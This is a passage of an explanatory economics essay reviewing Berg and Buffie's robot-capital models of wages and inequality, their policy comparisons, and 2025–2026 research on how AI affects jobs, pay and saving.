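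When robot productivity triples and σ₂ is 2.5, traditional capital falls by 4% in the first five years and doesn't pass its old level until year 14. Wages stay below their starting point until year 20. In the long run, wages are 24% higher, but output is 71% higher and labour's share of income has dropped from 61% to 44%.

The table shows how much of this comes from traditional capital. The middle columns give the long-run result if it could not grow.

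| σ₂ | Rise in robot productivity | Output, capital fixed | Wages, capital fixed | Output, full model | Wages, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | +21% | −11% | +71% | +24% |
| 5 | 50% | +12% | −9% | +47% | +8% |
| 10 | 30% | +12% | −11% | +202% | +12% |

In the last row, a modest improvement in robots triples output, and labour's share falls to about 23%. For small changes in the model, output rises σ₂ times as much as the wage does, so when people are easier to replace, the economy grows more and workers receive a smaller share of output.

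The benchmark results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. In the run where robot productivity triples, workers' loss over the whole path, with later years given less weight, is equivalent to about 1% of their initial consumption, while capitalists' gain is equivalent to 23.7% of theirs. Inequality rises greatly, but the outcome for workers is closer to a long stagnation than to ruin.

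### Growth that never stops

The recovery depends on robots not being able to do everything workers can. Normally, each extra building or robot earns less than the last because the number of workers is limited. If robots can do anything a worker can, this limit disappears. Capitalists can then nearly double output by doubling both kinds of capital, returns never fall back to normal, and growth continues indefinitely.

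Even if robots substitute perfectly for workers, they must be productive enough to earn more than the 11% return that investors require. A tiny improvement beyond that point is enough to start a runaway accumulation of capital, which Berg and colleagues called an economic "singularity" in the 2016 article. They were not referring to machines that make themselves more intelligent. If investment could adjust without cost, growth in the 2018 model would settle at half the gap between the return and 11%, so a return of 13% would give growth of 1% a year.

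Workers get none of the gains because they can charge no more than it costs to rent an equally capable robot, and better technology has lowered that cost. In the simulation, wages fall permanently by 13.4%, capitalists' income rises without limit, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

### Three objections from the optimists

In the benchmark model, robots compete with everyone at every task. Economists such as David Autor would reject that assumption. Autor had argued that automation also raises the value of tasks only people can do. Berg and colleagues built three variants to test whether such objections would change the outcome.

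In one variant robots can do only some tasks:

Q = F[H(K, L₂), V(L₁, bZ)]

L₁ is labour that competes with robots, L₂ is labour that works directly with traditional capital, and H combines L₂ with that capital. Workers can move freely between the two types of task and earn the same wage in both, so workers displaced by robots crowd into the remaining jobs and lower pay there. Wages avoid an initial fall only if traditional capital and L₂ can replace each other easily enough. With σ₁ at 0.5 and workers split equally between the tasks, the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and L₂ would have to be above 1.2 when σ₂ is 2.5, and above 2.93 when σ₂ is 5.

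Berg and colleagues considered such values implausibly large. That is fair for 2.93, but 1.2 is at the top of the range they cite for capital and labour. So if robots are only moderately good substitutes, the optimists have a better case than they allow.

In the long run, protecting some tasks makes the economy more equal but poorer than in the benchmark. When robot productivity triples, output rises by 45% and wages by 19%, both smaller gains, but labour receives 58% of income instead of 44%.

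Workers' short-run and long-run interests also conflict sharply in this variant. When robot productivity doubles and σ₂ is 2, wages fall by 0.8% at worst and end up 6.7% higher. When σ₂ is 10, they fall by 21.8% at worst and end up 52.8% higher. Wages recover in 12 years with a favorable combination of parameters, but most runs take 20 to 50 years, and one with σ₂ at 10 takes 142. When σ₂ is 20, wages are still about 1% below their starting level after 283 years.

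The variant with skilled labour is much harsher. Skilled workers, S, take the place of L₂:

Q = F[H(K, S), V(L, bZ)]

Low-skill workers can no longer move into the safer jobs. Their wages fall at first if σ₂ exceeds σ₁ divided by the combined cost share of traditional capital and skilled labour. That share is about 0.65, so the threshold is 0.77 when σ₁ is 0.5 and 1.54 when σ₁ is 1. Even the σ₂ value of 2.1 from historical data is above both thresholds.

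The argument for an eventual recovery does not extend to low-skill workers. Normal returns on capital still imply that the average wage rises, but low-skill wages can fall while skilled wages rise. Across the simulations, output rises by 30–105% and skilled wages by 56–157%, while low-skill wages fall by 26–56%. The low-skill group's share of income drops from 31% to between 8% and 18%.

These are the paper's most alarming figures, and they depend on the assumption that no unskilled worker ever becomes skilled. Berg and colleagues defended this assumption with American data. Between 1975 and 2015 the pay advantage of skilled workers rose by 80%, yet graduates' share of the hours worked by men early in their careers stayed at 40%. This is decent evidence that people respond slowly, but it covers only young men in one country, and it measures schooling, which is not quite the same as skill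 in the model. The real outcome is probably between this variant and the one where workers change tasks freely.

The last variant adds a sector that robots cannot enter, such as home nursing, primary schools or psychotherapy. As incomes rise, people spend more on these services, creating jobs that could absorb workers who lost their old ones. But low-skill pay rises only if the price of the services rises strongly. If the sector employs mainly low-skill workers, layoffs elsewhere provide it with plenty of cheap labour, so supply expands and the price hardly moves. If it relies more on skilled workers, the price does rise, but skilled workers get most of the benefit.

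Along most of the transition path, low-skill workers do even worse than without the protected sector, though in the very long run they do slightly less badly. Berg and colleagues did find cases in which everyone's wages rose by a few percent. In those cases, robots improved only a little and were not very close substitutes for people.

In every version of the model, income per person rises in the long run, by between 30% and 240%, and inequality gets worse. Berg and colleagues called their results "surprisingly robust". The results hold under different assumptions about which jobs robots can do, but every version has the same savers, the same flexible wages and robots that easily replace at least some people. Berg and colleagues granted that inequality will not increase if robots are poor substitutes for people or do very little of the economy's work. In their view, this would mean that no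 robot revolution was under way.

### Robots and roads

In the working paper, Berg and colleagues cite none of Buffie's earlier research and do not describe the robot model as an extension of it. However, the model's equations have much in common with those in his earlier work.

The robot benchmark most closely resembles the 2012 model of public investment. In both, the losses come early and the gains late, and hand-to-mouth households have no savings to live on in the meantime. A model in which everyone saves would leave out much of this hardship, and comparing only the start with the end would leave out nearly all of it.

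Both models also have two kinds of capital, each of which makes the other more profitable. This indirect effect is larger with robots. When robot productivity triples, growth in traditional capital accounts for about 70% of the long-run gain in output, compared with roughly half for private investment in the 2012 simulation. The models differ in that robots, unlike roads, compete with workers for jobs.

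The variant with a protected sector resembles the model in Buffie's 2001 book on trade. In both, each sector accumulates its own capital, and a change in one sector affects pay in the others as workers move between sectors.

The robot papers differ most from Buffie's early work in how they treat the labour market. Manufacturing pay is rigid in the model of Mexico, so a shock can put people out of work, whereas wages in the robot model fall as far as necessary to keep everyone employed. In the many rich countries with minimum wages and union agreements, some of the simulated pay cuts would probably become job losses, but the 2018 model can't show how many.

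It also leaves out foreign trade, which Buffie had spent the first half of his career studying. Berg and colleagues named trade as a priority for later work, and mentioned the automation of iPhone factories in China and the threat to call centres in India and the Philippines.

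## Policy proposals and the evidence since 2018

Berg and colleagues ended their 2016 article with two remedies. Education should build the creativity and skills that make people more useful alongside intelligent machines, and the government could tax capital to pay everyone a basic income.

Education would reduce the number of people who compete with robots, which could raise average wages and lower inequality. But Berg and colleagues thought robots might hold average wages down for a long time anyway. Since robots raise output per person, there is in principle enough to make everyone better off. A basic income would share out that extra output and leave wages as they are.

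The tax would be difficult to collect. Berg and colleagues warned that globalization and new technology had, if anything, made it easier for capital to escape taxation. They did not suggest a tax rate or say how large the payment should be.

### Tax cuts, roads or universities

In January 2024 the three economists returned to policy in *Searching for Wage Growth* (Berg, Buffie and colleagues, 2024), written with Mariarosaria Comunale and Chris Papageorgiou of the IMF. They asked whether familiar policies work differently in an economy with robot capital, and used US data to compare a corporate tax cut, more spending on infrastructure and more spending on higher education.

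Their model adapts the 2018 variant with skilled labour:

Q = G^η · F[H(S, K), V(L, Z)]

G is infrastructure, and η measures how much it raises the productivity of everything else. Low-skill workers make up the poorest 40% of households and save nothing. Skilled workers and capitalists save and can borrow abroad. These richer households pay for all three policies through lower government transfers, so the comparison leaves out the case where poor people pay.

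The tax cut resembles the American one of 2017. It lowers the total tax on capital income, including taxes on dividends and capital gains, from 40% to 34%. Savers want 6% a year after tax, so an investment had to earn 10% before tax at the old rate but needs only 9.1% at the new one. Investors keep adding capital until the before-tax return falls to 9.1%.

In a standard model, the extra capital raises everyone's pay by the same percentage. If robots easily replace low-skill workers, output rises by 1–2 percentage points more in the long run, and skilled pay rises at least as much as output. Low-skill pay barely rises, and in some runs it falls. This mildly supports the 2016 proposal. If a lower tax on capital does so little for low-skill pay, a higher one should do little harm, as long as the capital stays where the government can tax it.

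Infrastructure investment does better than the tax cut in every run of the model. Even if it returns only 10% a year, the bottom of the range of American estimates, output ends up 3–4 percentage points higher than with the tax cut, and low-skill pay rises substantially. This is because infrastructure attracts extra private investment, as in Buffie's models of poor countries.

In the model, infrastructure is equally useful to everyone. Berg and colleagues conceded that a better power grid probably helps capital more than labour, and that rural broadband probably does more for skilled workers and computers than for low-skill workers. A programme made up mostly of such projects would do less for low-skill pay than the simulations suggest.

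The direct return on education is only 7%, but each newly trained worker leaves the group that competes with robots and joins the group that robots make more productive. Both changes encourage investment in robots and then in traditional capital. In most simulations where robots easily replace low-skill workers, traditional capital grows two to five times as much as it does with the tax cut. Low-skill pay also rises more in the long run than under either of the other policies.

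Because education's biggest gains come late and go largely to the poor, its rank depends on how patient the government is and how much it cares about the poor. Berg and colleagues measured patience with a discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next year, which is 0.943 for private savers. The table gives the rankings in their preferred version of the model.

| The government's priorities | Best | Second | Third |
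|---|---|---|---|
| The same as private savers' | Infrastructure | Tax cut | Education |
| Discount factor higher by just over 0.0002 | Infrastructure | Education | Tax cut |
| Discount factor above 0.957 | Education | Infrastructure | Tax cut |
| As patient as private savers, with a small extra weight on the income of the poor | Education | Infrastructure | Tax cut |

At a discount factor of 0.943, $100 received in 30 years is worth about $17 today, compared with about $27 at 0.957. Many governments would claim to be at least that patient, and most would claim to care somewhat more about the poor, so the case for education looks strong in theory.

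The case for education spending is weaker in practice because, in the model, this spending produces skilled workers at a fixed rate, while the 2018 paper's own data showed that the supply of graduates responds slowly to higher pay. More money would help if the cause is a shortage of affordable university places, but if many young people leave school unprepared for university, the same money would produce fewer skilled workers than the model predicts.

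The results also depend on σ₂, the elasticity of substitution between robots and low-skill labour. For the 2024 paper, Berg and colleagues estimated it from American data for 1967 to 2020, using computing and communications equipment to represent robots and routine jobs to represent low-skill labour. The estimates ranged from 2.2 to 2.5, had risen since the 1990s, and stayed above 2 under two other forms of the output equation.

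That supports the central assumption of the robot papers, but Berg and colleagues called the equipment a "(poor) proxy". It excludes industrial robots and AI as such, and some of it replaces no low-skill workers. The estimates are better evidence about office computers than about the machines discussed in the 2018 paper.

### Whether AI spares skilled workers

The evidence below comes from other researchers, and nearly all of it is newer than the 2024 paper. Any account of how Buffie reads it would be a guess.

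Berg and colleagues saw a possible problem for their model in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In a footnote, they cited studies from 2023 that found the largest gains among lower-skilled, lower-paid workers. Firms that adopted the technology also tended to have more junior staff and fewer managers. If that pattern held, generative AI would be close to the opposite of robot capital as they had modelled it.

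AI seems to reach professional work first. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, compared the share of tasks that language models could do in theory with the share for which people actually used Claude. In computing and mathematics jobs, these shares were 94% and 33%. Workers in the most exposed jobs tended to be older, more educated and better paid, while cooks and bartenders had little or no exposure, thetimes.gr (2026) reported. In the 2024 paper's data, software developers, lawyers and researchers count as skilled labour.

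However, AI can help workers in exposed jobs as well as compete with them, so evidence on pay is more useful than measures of exposure. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used data from 2015 to 2025 to compare 321 occupations before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In occupations where people used AI heavily, real wage growth declined by 6.7% relative to other occupations, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant effect.

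This largely matches what the robot model predicts, including the fall in pay without a fall in jobs. But the study covers only about three years of AI use, and pay in low-wage service jobs moved unusually after the pandemic, so AI may not have caused all of the decline.

The evidence on hiring is different. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company, where by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person had risen, and a smaller share of new hires were in junior technical positions. Managers looked more for judgement and autonomy and less for technical expertise. The Decoder's report on Anthropic's exposure study likewise said that only young workers were showing the first warning signs.

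One AI company is not a typical employer, but its experience suggests that AI may replace some people in a profession while helping others, for example by replacing new programmers and helping experienced ones. The robot model can accommodate this because it does not define skill by schooling. The case for education is harder to reconcile with it. In the model, sending more people to university raises low-skill pay because graduates move out of competition with machines, and this effect weakens if AI takes over the jobs in which graduates start their careers.

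Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled this possibility for 2026 to 2030. In their model, AI takes over cognitive work, and the people it displaces must search for jobs in other occupations, so some are unemployed for a time. This cannot happen in the 2018 model. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

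### Machines that cost more than people

Physical robots are much further from causing a revolution. The index in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates how well existing robots can perform the tasks in American jobs. Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

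Firms buy a robot when it does a job for less than a person would charge. The simulations in the 2018 paper start with a large jump in what each robot can do for its price, which has not happened for most physical work. The 40-year figure is only an extrapolation, and cheaper parts or better software could shorten it considerably. But at the past rate of decline, a warehouse worker who is 50 today will retire well before robots are cheap enough to do most physical work.

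The papers count AI and computers as robot capital, so the index doesn't rule out an early shock. It suggests that software will arrive long before most of the hardware. The workers most exposed to physical robots do fit the papers' description of low-skill labour. They are less educated and lower paid than average, and many have driving or warehouse jobs. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in the more exposed jobs than in others.

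### Who saves, and who buys

Recent work has made it clearer how much depends on the 2018 model's assumption that capitalists do all the saving.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses fixed saving rates for wages and capital income to separate the effect of who earns the income from the effect of higher output. For example, suppose people save 5% of their wages and 40% of their income from capital. When wages make up 60% of national income, the country saves 19% of it. If automation cuts the wage share to 40%, the country saves 26%, even though neither saving rate has changed.

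Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, has found a much larger effect. In one simulation, growth reaches 11.7% a year if households choose how much to save, which doubles the economy in a little over six years. If saving stays at 23%, the same technology produces growth of 2.2%, and doubling takes about 32 years. These figures come from an excerpt of his research published on the blog Marginal Revolution and are reported in EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*. His working paper, *Saving for the Machines* (2026), came out on 2 November, about two weeks after the excerpt.

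Saving increases mainly because capital's share of income rises, which is close to the mechanism in the 2018 paper. The losses also fall on the same people, hand-to-mouth households, who lose the equivalent of between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that keeping their consumption on its old trend for a time would cost at most a fifth of GDP. That is more than 13 times the initial revenue loss from the tax cut in the 2024 paper, but an economy growing at 11.7% a year adds more than a fifth to its output in two years. His figures therefore strengthen the argument for a basic income if growth is that fast, but add little to it if growth is 2.2%.

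There are good reasons to doubt the higher figure. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable, because new technology takes a long and unpredictable time to affect GDP. Bond markets also show no sign of such a boom. The inflation-adjusted interest rate on ten-year bonds jumps from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation arrives in Fernández-Villaverde's simulation, but the actual American rate was 2.77% on 20 October 2026.

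Different assumptions about saving can even reverse the result. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on the blog Ghosts of Electricity, describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation reduces saving, as it does in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. The capital stock then runs down and the economy shrinks. The 2024 paper falls in between because its skilled workers save and its low-skill workers do not.

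The post also challenges the 2016 article's answer that the owners of capital would buy whatever the robots make. If the owners already have everything they want and nobody else has money, firms cut production and investment. This danger seems remote while rich people still want to build data centres, though assuming it won't happen doesn't rule it out.

The argument in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) does not assume satiated owners. If one of ten equal competitors replaces its staff with AI, it keeps all the savings in wages but bears only about a tenth of the lost sales, because its former workers spend less at all ten firms. Every firm has the same incentive, so together they automate more than is good for their own shareholders. Payments to workers need not solve this, because each firm still gains by automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on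 automation itself, equal to the losses that a firm causes for others. The problem does not arise in the 2018 model, which has full employment.

### New tasks and new demand

Optimists reply that people have always found other things to do. Berg and colleagues took this argument seriously in their 2016 article. They noted that an average American worker in 2015 needed about 17 weeks to earn a 1915 worker's annual income, and that fears about computers and jobs in the 1950s and early 1960s proved unfounded. Technology also helps workers directly, as mapping software helps taxi drivers, and people with higher incomes buy more of everything, including things other people make.

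The output equation in the robot papers leaves out kinds of work that don't yet exist. Berg and colleagues argued in 2024 that, on the questions they asked, their approach gives much the same answers as models that follow individual tasks. Their argument is reasonable for tasks that machines take over, but not for the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which could keep low-skill pay from falling.

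Some of the 2024 paper's own data support the optimists. Real wages in routine and non-routine jobs rose along similar paths, and the number of routine jobs stayed fairly stable for decades while computing equipment became far cheaper and more common. But these are broad averages, and the non-routine group includes both waiters and lawyers, so the averages could hide large losses for particular workers. In new work at Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found employees building tools to monitor their AI agents. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week.

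The historical record has become less reassuring, however. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by David Autor and others that found displacement had intensified over the past four decades and new work had not always kept up. American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, they blamed it for about a fifth of announced cuts, more than any other cause. But employers choose which reason to announce, and AI may sound better to investors than weak sales. The job-cut figures also exclude hiring over the same period.
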